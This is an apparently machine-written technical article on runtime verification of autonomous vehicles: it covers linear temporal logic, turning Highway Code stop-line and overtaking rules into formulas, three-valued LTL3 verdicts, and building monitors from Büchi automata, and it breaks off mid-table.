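# Runtime verification of autonomous vehicles with three-valued temporal-logic monitors: pass, fail and not-applicable verdicts

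## Monitoring a driving system: traces, temporal logic and verdicts

Runtime verification checks a computer system by observing it as it runs. An engineer writes a rule in a precise language, and a program called a monitor compares the system's behaviour with that rule. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as a device that reads a finite record of a run and yields a verdict.

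In autonomous driving, the rule is often a traffic rule. For example, a car must stand still at a stop line before crossing it. A driving examiner checks this by eye, whereas a monitor can check it from data at every stop line on every drive.

Regulators have begun to ask for this kind of evidence. In June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers will have to show that their vehicles comply with traffic rules in simulation, on test tracks and in real traffic. They must also monitor performance after deployment and equip each vehicle to record safety-relevant data. The United Nations (2026) notified states of the adopted text on 30 July, and the regulation will not apply in those that object or opt out.

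The monitor observes the automated driving system. The *Revised Amendment proposal to the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic* (UNECE, 2020), submitted by eight governments, defines this system as hardware and software that together exercise "dynamic control" of a vehicle on a sustained basis. Dynamic control includes steering, controlling speed, monitoring the road, responding to events, and planning and signalling manoeuvres. Engineers commonly divide this work into perception, prediction and planning, and *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) organises its survey of the field along similar lines.

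At a stop line, the cycle goes roughly like this. Perception finds the line, the sign and the other road users; the standards body BSI (2023) describes this step as detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events. Prediction estimates where those users will be in the next few seconds. Planning picks a path and a speed, in this case braking to a halt, and the system turns the plan into steering and brake commands. The cycle repeats many times a second with new sensor data.

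### From a drive to a trace

A monitor for the stop-line rule needs very little of all this. It needs the answers to a few yes-or-no questions at each time step. Logicians call a yes-or-no statement about one time step an atomic proposition, and three will do to begin with:

- `at_line`: the car is at a stop line and has not yet crossed it
- `still`: the car is standing still
- `crossing`: the car is driving over the line

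At every step the monitor receives the set of propositions that are true at that moment. The sequence of these sets is the trace. A car that stops properly might leave this one:

`{} {at_line} {at_line, still} {at_line, still} {crossing} {}`

A car that rolls through without stopping might leave this one:

`{} {at_line} {at_line} {crossing} {}`

The empty set `{}` stands for a step at which none of the three propositions is true, such as ordinary driving between junctions. Three propositions allow eight different sets. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, treat such sets as the letters of an alphabet, so a trace is a word and a rule is a collection of permitted words. Checking a drive then means checking whether its word is in the collection.

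The monitor has no access to anything the engineer leaves out of the propositions. With the three above, it cannot distinguish a stop line at a stop sign from one at a green traffic light, and it would fail a car for driving through on green. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, therefore count the choice of observations as part of writing the specification. They also note that some monitoring methods allow only one event per step. Allowing a set of events at each step suits driving data better, since a car can be at the line and standing still at the same moment.

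A trace also records the order of events but not the time between them. A two-second halt appears as twenty sets containing `still` if the vehicle is observed ten times a second, but only two if it is observed once a second.

### The temporal operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for statements about such sequences. Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Its formulas combine atomic propositions with the connectives "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), and with operators that refer to later steps. The table gives the five operators needed here. The dots mean that the last set repeats forever, because an LTL formula is true or false of an infinite trace.

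| Operator | Driving example | Holds on | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, always | `G ¬speeding`: the car never speeds | `{} {} {} …` | `{} {speeding} {} …` |
| F, eventually | `F still`: the car stands still at some point | `{} {} {still} …` | `{} {} {} …` |
| X, next | `X braking`: the car brakes at the next step | `{} {braking} {} …` | `{braking} {} {} …` |
| U, until | `¬crossing U still`: the car does not cross until it stands still, and at some point it does stand still | `{} {still} {crossing} {} …` | `{} {crossing} {} …` |
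| W, weak until | `¬crossing W still`: the car does not cross until it stands still, but it need not ever stand still | `{} {} {} …` | `{} {crossing} {} …` |

The other temporal operators, apart from X, follow from the definition of U. The formula φ U ψ holds at step *i* if ψ holds at some step *k* ≥ *i* and φ holds at every step from *i* up to but not including *k*. "Eventually ψ" is then the same as "true U ψ", and "always φ" is the same as "not eventually not φ".

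U and W differ only when ψ never holds. In *Linear temporal logic*, Randour warns students that φ holding forever does not satisfy φ U ψ, and defines φ W ψ as "φ U ψ, or always φ". If a car approaches a stop line but turns into a driveway just before it without stopping, the trace is `{} {} {} …`, on which the formula with U fails and the formula with W holds. The driver has not broken the stop rule, so W is closer to that rule.

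A formula without the "always" operator `G` at the front is evaluated only from the first step of a trace, so engineers put a requirement inside `G` to cover every occasion on a drive. Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues (2023), in *Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving*, give the example `G(por → (sd U pos))`, which means that whenever a pedestrian is on the road (`por`), the car slows down (`sd`) until the pedestrian is on the sidewalk (`pos`). An "if … then" statement is also true wherever its "if" part is false, so this formula holds on an empty road even though the car has never slowed for anyone.

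The next operator, X, needs care. RWTH Aachen's *Linear temporal logic* uses it for a traffic light that must not turn green immediately after red, `G(red → ¬X green)`. That formula is harmless, but `G(green → X yellow)`, meant to express that yellow follows green, fails as soon as a camera records green twice in a row. For this reason, Bartocci and colleagues call formulas that depend on the order of single steps fragile. Plain LTL also doesn't measure time in seconds. For rules with a time limit, extensions such as metric temporal logic attach an interval to the operator. Mehdipour and colleagues write `sd U[0,5] stop` for a car that must slow down and come to a complete stop within five seconds.

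### Model checking, testing and runtime verification

There are older ways to check whether a system follows a rule, and an engineer may well use all of them on the same car.

Model checking uses a model that describes the system's possible states and the steps between them. A program searches every run that the model allows for one that breaks the rule. If it finds none, the result covers even situations that no car has yet met. However, the number of states often grows too large to enumerate, and in driving the model has to include the surroundings as well as the car. Mehdipour and colleagues found that most formal verification of driving is limited to vehicle following, lane keeping and lane changing, because suitable models of the environment and full sets of formal traffic rules are hard to produce.

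Testing runs the real system, or a simulation of it, on inputs that a tester has chosen. For the stop line, these might be approaches at several speeds on dry and wet tarmac. The tester compares what happens with what should happen, sometimes using a program called a test oracle. A monitor is close to being such an oracle, and Bauer and colleagues name differences of emphasis between the two. Testers usually write an oracle by hand, whereas a tool generates a monitor from a formula, and runtime verification uses whatever inputs arise on the road instead of supplying its own.

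Runtime verification checks only a single run of a system. It requires no model of the system, so it also works on a black box, such as a driving system built around a neural network or a supplier's component that comes without source code. It is also computationally easier than model checking. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two methods using nondeterministic automata, the simple abstract machines that both rely on. Model checking involves deciding whether one automaton accepts every word that another accepts, which is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Runtime verification involves checking a single word, for which a logarithmic amount is enough if the algorithm may guess.

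The drawback of this saving is that a clean drive is evidence only about that drive. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitors that stay in the finished product as "testing forever", which is fair, though such a test finds a fault only once the car is on the road. They also see monitors as a complement to proofs. For example, a proof that a car can always stop before the line may assume a certain grip between tyre and road, and a monitor can check during the drive whether that assumption is true.

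### Online and offline monitoring

Online monitoring checks a run step by step while the car drives, and offline monitoring checks a recording of the run afterwards.

An online monitor must process observations as fast as they arrive. Otherwise, as *Tooling Offline Runtime Verification against Interaction Models* (2024) notes, they pile up until memory runs out. The monitor therefore has to handle each step without going back over the whole drive. An offline monitor can run slowly on a large computer, read the recording several times, and apply rules devised after the drive. The data recorders that the new UN regulations require would suit offline monitoring.

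Mehdipour and colleagues nevertheless found that online monitoring is more common than offline monitoring in autonomous driving. Driving traces are long and take a lot of storage, and a verdict after the trip comes too late for the car to recover or shut down. In the strict sense, runtime verification only detects that a system has kept or broken a rule, and another component handles any reaction, including recovery or shutdown.

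Online monitoring can run on modest hardware. *SENTIL* (2026) describes a tool that checked 60 specifications during two hours of driving in a real autonomous vehicle. The tool ran on a Raspberry Pi 4, a computer about the size of a bank card, which drew less than four watts. It detected 23 violations and took no longer per step at congested intersections than on quiet highways. It uses a probabilistic temporal logic, which is a heavier formalism than LTL.

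### Endless formulas, finite drives

LTL formulas describe infinite traces, but a drive is finite, and during the drive an online monitor has only the trace recorded so far. This mismatch is the central difficulty in using LTL for monitoring.

After ten minutes of lawful driving, `G ¬speeding` is neither true nor false, because the car has not broken the limit but may do so later. `F still` becomes true for good once the car halts, but no amount of driving without a halt makes it false. Repetition in the drive does not settle either formula. In model checking, a run that returns to an earlier state can repeat the same loop forever, but a monitor sees only a few variables, so two moments that look alike in the trace may differ in the variables it does not see.

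Logicians have given LTL two-valued readings on finite traces. In one that Bartocci and colleagues describe, "always φ" is true if the trace ends without a violation, and "eventually φ" is false if φ has not occurred. This reading is a poor fit for a monitor in a moving car, since a "true" verdict can turn into "false" one step later. Bauer and colleagues therefore use three verdicts in their version of the logic, LTL3: true if every continuation of the trace would satisfy the formula, false if none would, and inconclusive, written "?", otherwise.

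The program that produces these verdicts is a finite-state machine. It has a fixed number of states, is in exactly one of them at a time, and has a table that gives the next state for each current state and input. For example, a coin-operated turnstile is either locked or unlocked. A coin unlocks it, and a push through locks it again. It does not record how many people have passed. The machines that Bauer and colleagues build also have an output label on each state, so the output depends only on the current state.

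Three states are enough to monitor `¬crossing U still`. The machine starts in a state labelled "?" and stays there as long as the car neither stands still nor crosses. If a set containing `still` arrives, it moves to a state labelled "true"; if the set contains `crossing` but not `still`, it moves to a state labelled "false". It never leaves either state, so monitoring can stop. Bauer and colleagues draw the same machine for a C++ program that must not start a thread (a parallel strand of work) before it has finished initialising. The machine has to store only its current state, however long the drive.

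The third verdict could therefore mean two different things. "Inconclusive" means that the trace so far could still continue in a way that keeps the rule or in a way that breaks it. "Not applicable" means that the rule has had nothing to govern, for example because the car never came to a stop line. LTL3 has no output for this second case. If the rule must hold at every stop line, its monitor outputs the same "?" after an hour on a motorway, after forty correct stops, and while the car is approaching a line. Someone who takes "?" to mean "not applicable" will dismiss a rule that is currently in force or discard the record of forty correct stops. Counting violations is also misleading, because a car that has only driven on motorways has zero violations at stop lines. *Silent Success* (2026), a paper about release gates, the automatic checks that software must pass before it is published, traces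 this fault to the two-valued verdict, under which a gate that examined nothing finds zero violations and so reports a pass.

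## Writing a traffic rule as a temporal formula

Traffic rules are written for human drivers, so they must be translated into formulas over yes-or-no propositions before a monitor can check them. Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues, in *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, split this translation into two steps. Codification turns the sentence into logic and can leave terms such as "overtaking" or "safe distance" undefined. Concretisation then defines those terms using positions, speeds and accelerations.

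Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, describe a procedure for the UK Highway Code, and Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, describe one for German motorway law. Together they come to six steps:

1. Choose the legal text.
2. Split it into clauses that someone could test.
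3. Replace vague words with measurable ones.
4. Name the propositions.
5. Write the formula in the shape "under these conditions, if trigger, then obligation".
6. Have lawyers and engineers review it.

### Choosing the text and splitting it into clauses

The stop-line rule comes from Rule 171 of the Highway Code, which *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (Alves and Schwammberger, 2022) also uses as an example. Where a Stop sign and a solid white line mark a junction, drivers have to halt before crossing the line and then wait for a safe gap. In the Highway Code, "MUST" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks advice, so breaking Rule 171 is more serious than ignoring the overtaking advice in Rules 162 and 163.

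The text of the traffic code is often not enough to write a formula, so Maierhofer and colleagues also drew on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and lawyers' advice. German law, for example, prohibits drivers from endangering anyone behind them when they pull out to overtake. A strict reading might rule out any manoeuvre that makes a following car brake, but Rizaldi and colleagues found that German courts allow this if the following driver can slow down safely. Their formula therefore requires only a safe distance to the rear.

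Harper and colleagues write a separate check for every subject-verb-object clause, and a single Highway Code rule can easily need five to ten checks. Rule 171 has two clauses, one about stopping and one about the gap, and merging them is risky. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) paraphrases the rule as stopping at the junction until there is a safe gap. Written literally as `stop U gap`, this holds immediately if the gap is already there when the car arrives, so a car could satisfy it by driving over the line at an empty junction without stopping. The worked example therefore uses only the stopping clause. The gap clause needs its own formula, such as `G(crossing → gap)`.

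Some clauses are left out of the formula because nobody outside the vehicle can test them. Rule 163 advises drivers not to assume that they can follow another vehicle that is overtaking, and to glance into the blind spot before moving out. Position and speed data cannot show whether a driver did either. Harper and colleagues excluded such clauses because there is no standard for vehicles to report their perceptions and decisions. Irvine, Bruto da Costa and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Structured Natural Language for expressing Rules of the Road* about any clause that begins "be aware that". An engineer can sometimes test an observable consequence instead. For example, "Watch out for pedestrians" could become a check that the car never enters the junction while a pedestrian is crossing, although a car that never looked would also pass on an empty road.

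For the clauses that remain, Irvine and colleagues propose rewriting each one in a fixed form of English before translating it into logic. The form is "IF a situation arises, you MUST do something, UNLESS an exception applies". Lawyers can read this more easily than logic, and engineers can translate it more easily than the original. It does not remove vagueness, however. For example, their version of Rule 162 still contains "Road is Clear Ahead" and a distance that is "Suitable".

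### Making vague words measurable

Maierhofer and colleagues explain that traffic law is imprecise for a reason: courts have to judge cases in which evidence is missing. An automated vehicle records the scene around it, so its engineers can afford more precision. These are some of the definitions that Maierhofer and colleagues chose:

| Term | Measurable definition |
|---|---|
| Standing still | Speed within 0.01 m/s of zero |
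| In congestion | At least three vehicles ahead in the same lane at 10 km/h or less |
| Only slightly faster | Less than 20 km/h faster than the other vehicle |
| Braking abruptly, with no vehicle ahead | Deceleration of more than 2 m/s² |

None of these numbers is in the law. Manas and Paschke's *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions* sets the limit for standing still at 0.1 m/s, ten times the limit Maierhofer and colleagues use. A car crossing a stop line at 0.05 m/s counts as stopped under the first limit but not the second.

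For simple clauses, Harper and colleagues translate the text directly. They take one clause, rephrase it as a question that an outside observer could answer, write a logical condition in nearly the same words and review it by hand. One clause of Rule 163 tells drivers not to get too close to the vehicle they intend to overtake. The question is then whether the distance to that vehicle is less than some set value when the car begins to cross the centre line. The clause gives no value, so Harper and colleagues chose the car's full stopping distance. They fitted a formula to the Highway Code's table of typical stopping distances:

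`SD = 0.300v + (0.058 − 0.011v + 0.015v²)`

Here v is the speed in miles per hour and SD is in metres. The first term is the distance the car covers while a human driver reacts, and the bracket is the braking distance. At 30 mph, SD is 9.0 + 13.2 = 22.2 metres, and at 60 mph it is 71.4 metres.

Other engineers would define the safe distance differently. If one car follows another and both drive at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the formula above gives 87 metres, enough to stop even if the car in front stopped instantly. Rizaldi and colleagues also account for the distance the car in front needs to brake. In their example, with a reaction time of one second and equal brakes, the safe distance is 30 metres. Maierhofer and colleagues assume a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and nearly equal brakes, which gives about 11 metres. The same drive could therefore pass one monitor and fail another, although both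 check for a "safe distance".

Rizaldi and colleagues derived their safe distance from the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can, and the car behind keeps its speed during the reaction time and then does the same. The cars cannot collide if the rear car stops before the point where the front car started braking, and they must collide if it would stop beyond the front car's final position. If its stopping point lies between those two positions, the check also has to compare the cars' positions over time, because a faster car with stronger brakes can hit the front car while both are still moving.

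They proved this check correct with the theorem prover Isabelle, which verifies each step of a mathematical proof. Isabelle then generated the code from the definitions. The proof assumes exact real numbers, but their example ran on floating-point numbers, which are rounded.

Some clauses need a physical model before they can be written as conditions. Under Rule 162, drivers should make sure the road is sufficiently clear ahead before overtaking. How much clear road is needed depends on the vehicles' speeds and on how briskly the driver overtakes. Harper and colleagues modelled the manoeuvre in three stages (pulling out, passing and cutting in) and derived how far away an oncoming car must be at the start.

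They tried the check on three simulated runs in which a car passed a parked vehicle at 25 mph, always on the same path. The oncoming car was 76, 58 or 36 metres away at the start, and the runs ended in a safe pass, a near miss of less than a metre and a head-on collision. The check's verdicts depended on the driving style it assumed:

- With a relaxed style, all three runs failed, including the safe one.
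- With the medium style, which was closest to what the car actually did, only the safe run passed.
- With an aggressive style, which needs only 40 metres, the near miss passed too.

A monitor outside the car has no access to the car's planned style, so the engineer has to assume one. A cautious assumption will produce some false alarms.

### From propositions to the formula

The stop-line rule needs three propositions, which refine those in the earlier traces:

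- `a`: the car enters the approach zone of a line with a Stop sign
- `s`: the car stands still in that zone, behind the line
- `c`: the car crosses the line

The approach zone needs a length. Alves and Schwammberger count a car as being at a junction once it is closer than a certain distance, and leave the value open because it depends on several factors. A 30-metre zone would be too long for a stop line, because a car that stopped third in a queue and then followed the others over the line would count as having stopped. If the zone is shorter than a car, usually only the first car in the queue can be in it.

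The proposition `a` is true only at the step when the car enters the zone. If it stayed true throughout the zone, the rule would start again when a car that had stopped correctly rolled forward the last metre. The car would then fail for crossing without a second stop.

Harper and colleagues borrow the shape of the formula from computer hardware design, where engineers write checks as "under these conditions, if this trigger, then this expectation". In LTL this becomes `G((conditions ∧ trigger) → obligation)`. The conditions also determine when a check applies at all. For the stop line, the condition is the Stop sign with its solid line and the trigger is entering the zone. The proposition `a` combines the two, so a stop line at a green traffic light never makes it true. The obligation is not to cross until the car has stood still, so the whole rule is:

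`G(a → (¬c W s))`

The table tests this formula on five short drives and compares it with a version that uses U instead of W.

| Drive | Trace | With W | With U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops, then crosses | `{} {a} {s} {s} {c} {} …` | Holds | Holds |
| Rolls through | `{} {a} {} {c} {} …` | Fails | Fails |
| Stops at one line, rolls through the next | `{a} {s} {c} {} {a} {c} {} …` | Fails | Fails |
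| Turns off before the line | `{} {a} {} {} …` | Holds | Fails |
| Stays on the motorway | `{} {} {} …` | Holds | Holds |

As in the earlier example of the car that turned into a driveway, the two versions differ only for the car that turns off. Rule 171 restricts only crossing, so W is the right operator. With W, the car's obligation stays open after it turns off, until it next stops at a stop line. This doesn't change the verdict on the whole drive, but it matters to anyone who counts episodes.

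Harper and colleagues sort checks into four types. Every type except invariants has a reference point, the step relative to which the condition must hold.

| Type | When the condition must hold | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant | At every step | The car never reverses on a motorway |
| Execution condition | At the reference point | The car is far enough from the vehicle ahead as it starts to overtake |
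| Pre-condition | Before the reference point | The indicator has been on for five seconds when the car enters an exit lane |
| Post-condition | After the reference point | A car that starts indicating for an exit takes it within a set time |

Pre-conditions and post-conditions can cover a period of time, as in these examples, or a particular moment, such as whether the indicator was on at the last exit sign. The stop-line rule could be a pre-condition of crossing, with the monitor checking for an earlier stop whenever the car crosses. The formula above instead starts from the approach and treats the rule as a post-condition, so before the car reaches the line, a monitor can show that it still has to stop.

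### Exceptions and conflicting rules

Suppose a police officer waves the car through, and let `e` be true while that happens. An engineer can put the exception in the premise, the "if" part of the formula, or in the conclusion:

- Premise: `G((a ∧ ¬e) → (¬c W s))`
- Conclusion: `G(a → (¬c W (s ∨ e)))`

If the exception is in the premise, the officer's signal counts only if it is visible at the step when the car enters the zone, and it then keeps the rule from being triggered. If the exception is in the conclusion, a signal at any time before the crossing releases the car from having to stop, so the verdict can be a pass even though the car never stopped.

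*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) puts exceptions in the premise. Maierhofer and colleagues put some in the premise and others in the conclusion. Their safe-distance rule gives a car three seconds to restore the distance after another vehicle cuts in. Its simplified form is `G((ahead ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in_starts) → safe_distance)`, where `O[0,3]` means "at some point in the last three seconds". Their rule against driving faster than traffic to the left has its exceptions in the conclusion, joined by "or". For example, a car may pass a congested lane if it drives only slightly faster.

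An exception added with "or" can permit an action that its writer meant to require. Manas and Paschke start from a rule that a car at a red light must stand still in front of the stop line, then add, with an "or", that it may cross the line if an emergency vehicle is behind it. In their test, a car that stays put and blocks the emergency vehicle counts as a violation. However, the formula holds for this car, because standing still in front of the line remains acceptable. Requiring the car to cross takes a separate formula with the emergency vehicle as its trigger, and the red-light rule must then exclude that case in its premise.

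Rules can also conflict. Alves and Schwammberger give the example of a red light with a green arrow for turning, where one rule forbids what another allows. LTL has no operator for "may", so an engineer writes the permission as an exception to the prohibition: `G((red ∧ ¬arrow) → ¬c)`. Conflicting duties are harder to handle, since no drive can satisfy both. Mehdipour and colleagues describe "rulebooks", which rank rules by priority. For instance, keeping clear of pedestrians might rank above staying in lane, and staying in lane above the speed limit.

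One method based on rulebooks fails a drive only if the car had an alternative that would have broken only less important rules. A monitor that reads a single trace has no information about alternatives, but it can report a verdict for each rule and leave the ranking of rules to a later analysis. Alves and Schwammberger doubt that one ranking can fit every situation.

### When LTL is enough

LTL is enough for the stop-line rule because only the order of events matters. LTL can also express rules about measured quantities such as speed if a separate program compares each quantity with a threshold and passes the yes-or-no result to the monitor, as Maierhofer and colleagues do.

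Metric temporal logic (MTL) is better when the rule contains a time, such as the three seconds after a cut-in. If the law required a three-second halt at a stop line, the formula would be `G(a → (¬c W G[0,3] s))`. LTL can also express a deadline as a number of steps at a fixed sampling rate, but the formula soon becomes long.

Rizaldi and colleagues formalised the German rule that an overtaking driver must return to the right lane as soon as possible. They first wrote it as `G(merging ↔ safe_to_return)`, which requires the car to start merging exactly when there is enough room. A simulated overtaking manoeuvre failed this formula because the car did not start to merge at every step where returning was safe. They then weakened the formula to `G(merging → safe_to_return)`, and the manoeuvre passed. However, a car that stays in the left lane forever also satisfies the weaker formula, so it no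 longer requires the driver to return as soon as possible. They suggest using a logic with real time to allow the driver a certain period. One could write `G(room_appears → F[0,3] merging)`, where `room_appears` is true at the step when returning becomes safe.

Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly on measured values and can also give the margin by which a car keeps or breaks a rule. The speed limit becomes `G[0,T](v < v_max)`, where T is the length of the drive. In a 50 km/h zone, a car that reaches at most 48 km/h keeps the rule by a margin of 2, and one that reaches 53 breaks it by 3. Mehdipour and colleagues found that STL was the preferred logic for rules of the road and that this margin was one of its main advantages. The margin is useful for finding near misses and for training or tuning a planner, but STL has no advantage over the simpler logic for a pass or fail verdict on stopping.

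### Reviewing the formula

Harper and colleagues found that manual review was the only practical way to check a formula against the legal text. Maierhofer and colleagues make this easier by writing a precise version of each rule in ordinary language first, which lawyers can check without reading logic. Engineers can also run a formula on short invented drives, as in the table above, after agreeing with the lawyers what each result should be. This quickly reveals several common mistakes:

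| Mistake | Formula | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| No "always" | `a → (¬c W s)` | Any drive that starts away from a stop line passes, even if the car rolls through one later |
| "And" instead of "if … then" | `G(a ∧ (¬c W s))` | Every drive fails as soon as the car is on open road |
| "Next" instead of "until" | `G(a → X s)` | Correct stops fail unless the car is already still one step after entering the zone |
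| Until instead of weak until | `G(a → (¬c U s))` | A car that turns off before the line fails |
| A lasting state as the trigger | `G(in_zone → (¬c W s))` | A car that stops and then rolls forward to the line fails |

Formalising a rule can also easily turn a permission into a duty. Rule 236 of the Highway Code forbids fog lights unless visibility is seriously reduced. Irvine and colleagues' structured version also requires drivers to turn them on in fog when visibility is seriously reduced, which Rule 236 does not. A monitor built from the structured version would fail a driver who left the lights off in those conditions.

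Alves, Dennis and Fisher, in *Formalisation and Implementation of Road Junction Rules on an Autonomous Vehicle*, make a similar change to Rule 170, under which a driver may enter a junction once nobody is crossing and there is a safe gap. Their formula has roughly the form `G(watch U (clear ∧ gap)) → F enter`. They use it to derive plans for a software agent that drives the car, and it works as an outline of such a plan. As a monitor's formula, it would wrongly pass a car that drives straight in without looking, because the car does eventually enter, and wrongly fail a car that watches properly, finds a gap and then turns back. A monitor needs only the prohibition on entering without a clear junction and a safe gap, `G(enter → (clear ∧ gap))`.

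In the overtaking check by Harper and colleagues, the question is whether the distance is too small, so "yes" means a violation, but the logical condition is true when the distance is large enough. Mixing up the two would fail nearly all careful drivers. The condition also applies at every step where the car overlaps the centre line, including its return to its own lane. The vehicle it has just overtaken is then behind it, so a normal return could count as driving too close.

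High pass rates also need checking. Maierhofer and colleagues ran their formulas on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them from real traffic on German motorways. About 63% kept a safe distance, 78% kept to the speed limits and 37% obeyed every rule tested. The researchers reported that 100% obeyed the rule on forming an emergency lane in congestion, although the recordings contained no situation that called for one. By contrast, they left out a rule about access ramps because the recordings had no ramps.

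## Building the three-valued monitor from the formula

LTL3 defines which verdict a monitor should output for `G(a → (¬c W s))` after each step of a drive. A mechanical procedure turns the formula into a finite-state machine that outputs this verdict.

### The LTL3 verdict

Let u be the trace recorded so far, and let σ be an infinite sequence of sets that might follow it, so that uσ is a complete trace. In the notation of Bauer and colleagues, the verdict on a formula φ after u is true if every uσ satisfies φ, false if none does, and "?" otherwise.

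After `{} {a}`, for example, the verdict on the stop-line rule is "?", because the car may or may not stop before it crosses. After `{} {a} {c}` the verdict is false, because nothing the car does later can undo the crossing.

The definition covers every σ, including sequences that no car could produce. A car one metre from the line at 50 km/h can no longer stop in time, but the verdict stays "?" until the car crosses, because the logic allows `{s}` as the next set. A monitor that includes a model of the system can exclude such continuations. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (Leucker, 2025) mentions monitors that use the observed program to predict how a run might evolve. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) define a monitor relative to a model of the system and to what an observer can see of it. A monitor with a model could fail the car a few steps earlier,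 but its verdicts would depend on the model being right, and it would not work on a black box.

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, argue that "?" is best understood as a missing truth value, because the complete trace will either satisfy the formula or not, but the part seen so far does not settle which. For example, `F s ∨ F ¬s` means "the car is stationary at some point, or moving at some point". This is true before the first observation, since one of the two must hold at the first step, but each half on its own is still "?". In `F s ∨ F c`, both halves are also "?", and so is the whole. There is therefore no truth table for "?", and a tool cannot work out the verdict on a long formula from the verdicts on its parts. It has to translate the formula as a whole. Amjad and colleagues show that the parts do combine if one works with the sets of traces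 that settle each part instead of with verdicts, and they checked their proofs in Isabelle.

### What two verdicts would hide

Bauer and colleagues explain the need for a third verdict with a common fault in C++ programs. Some objects are created before the main function starts, in an order that the language leaves undefined. If one of them starts a thread then, the thread may rely on a lock that does not exist yet. The formula `¬spawn U init` prohibits this by requiring that no thread start until initialisation has finished.

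The formula has the same shape as `¬crossing U still`, so after each step a run has broken the rule for good, has kept it for good, or is still undecided. With only two verdicts, an engineer has to count undecided runs as either true or false. If they count as false, the monitor raises an alarm every time the program starts. If they count as true, a test that ends early passes a program that might have started a thread a moment later, and the tester cannot distinguish this pass from that of a program that finished initialising properly. Bauer and colleagues consider knowing that a rule is definitely satisfied as important as detecting failures.

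### Two automata for two questions

The verdict depends on whether some continuation of the trace can still satisfy the rule and whether some continuation can still violate it. The procedure builds one automaton for each question and then runs them side by side.

The construction starts with the formula φ and its negation ¬φ. For the stop-line rule, ¬φ is `F(a ∧ (¬s U (c ∧ ¬s)))`, meaning that at some point the car enters the zone and then crosses without having stood still. Negating the formula adds only one symbol, whereas complementing a finished automaton takes a lot of computation.

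The next step is to translate each formula into a Büchi automaton, a finite-state machine that reads infinite traces. The automaton can be nondeterministic, meaning that the same state and input may allow several next states, or none. An infinite trace has no last step, so acceptance cannot depend on where the machine stops. Some states are marked as accepting, and the automaton accepts a trace if at least one way of choosing next states passes through accepting states infinitely often.

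The translation splits each temporal operator into a part about the current step and a part about the rest of the trace. For example, `¬c W s` is the same as "`s` now, or else no `c` now and `¬c W s` from the next step on". Each state of the automaton stands for what must hold from the next step on. For the stop-line rule this gives two small automata, here called "keep" (built from φ) and "break" (built from ¬φ):

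| Automaton | State | Moves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | `idle` | To `open` on `a` without `s` or `c`; no move on `a` and `c` without `s`; otherwise stays |
| Keep | `open` | To `idle` on `s`; no move on `c` without `s`; otherwise stays |
| Break | `watch` | Can always stay; can also go to `armed` on `a` without `s` or `c`, or to `broken` on `a` and `c` without `s` |
| Break | `armed` | To `broken` on `c` without `s`; no move on `s`; otherwise stays |
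| Break | `broken` | Always stays |

In the keep automaton, `idle` means that the car has no duty, and `open` means that it still has to stop before crossing. Both states are accepting because the weak until allows a car to wait forever. In the break automaton, only `broken` is accepting. This automaton is nondeterministic, so when the car enters a zone, one run can move to `armed` while another stays in `watch`. If the car then stops correctly, the run in `armed` has no move left, but the run in `watch` continues to the next stop line.

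### Testing each state

A monitor never receives an infinite trace, so the procedure has to convert these automata into ordinary ones that read finite traces. To do so, it runs an emptiness test on each state, which determines whether the automaton would accept any infinite trace if it started there. The test searches for a path from the state to a loop that contains an accepting state, and standard algorithms do this in time proportional to the size of the automaton.

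Every state of the stop-line automata passes the emptiness test, which matters more for rules that interact. Suppose an electric van must charge at some point on its trip but must not charge once it has entered the motorway: `F charge ∧ G(motorway → G ¬charge)`. A van that enters the motorway without having charged can no longer satisfy both rules. The keep automaton can still move at every step, because each step without charging is allowed, but it never returns to an accepting state. Only the emptiness test detects this, which lets the monitor output false when the van enters the motorway.

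Two separate monitors would never report this van if it didn't charge again. The monitor for `F charge` would stay at "?" for the rest of the trip because charging remains logically possible, and the monitor for the motorway rule would stay at "?" because the van obeys that rule. Splitting a rule into many small checks makes the results easier to read but may lose early warnings of this kind.

The procedure then treats each Büchi automaton as an ordinary finite automaton whose accepting states are those that passed the test. One of the two automata recognises the finite traces that have a continuation satisfying the formula, and the other recognises those that have a continuation violating it (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021, *Towards Partial Monitoring*).

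### Determinisation, product and minimisation

The two finite automata may still be nondeterministic, but a monitor needs exactly one next state for each input. The standard subset construction makes them deterministic by building a new automaton in which each state is the set of states the old one could be in. The procedure converts the Büchi automata to finite automata first because this construction works for every finite automaton, whereas some Büchi automata have no deterministic Büchi equivalent.

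The keep automaton of the stop-line rule is already deterministic, but it sometimes has no move. For this case, the subset construction adds the empty set as a state, called `stuck`. It also turns the break automaton into a deterministic one with four states: {`watch`}, {`watch`, `armed`}, {`watch`, `broken`} and {`watch`, `armed`, `broken`}. All four contain `watch`, and from `watch` the car can always reach another stop line and roll through it. There is therefore always a continuation that breaks the rule, so the monitor can never output true.

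The procedure next combines the two deterministic automata into a single machine, the product. Each of its states is a pair, with one state from each automaton, and both halves move on every input. The output follows from whether each half is accepting:

| Some continuation keeps the rule | Some continuation breaks the rule | Output |
|---|---|---|
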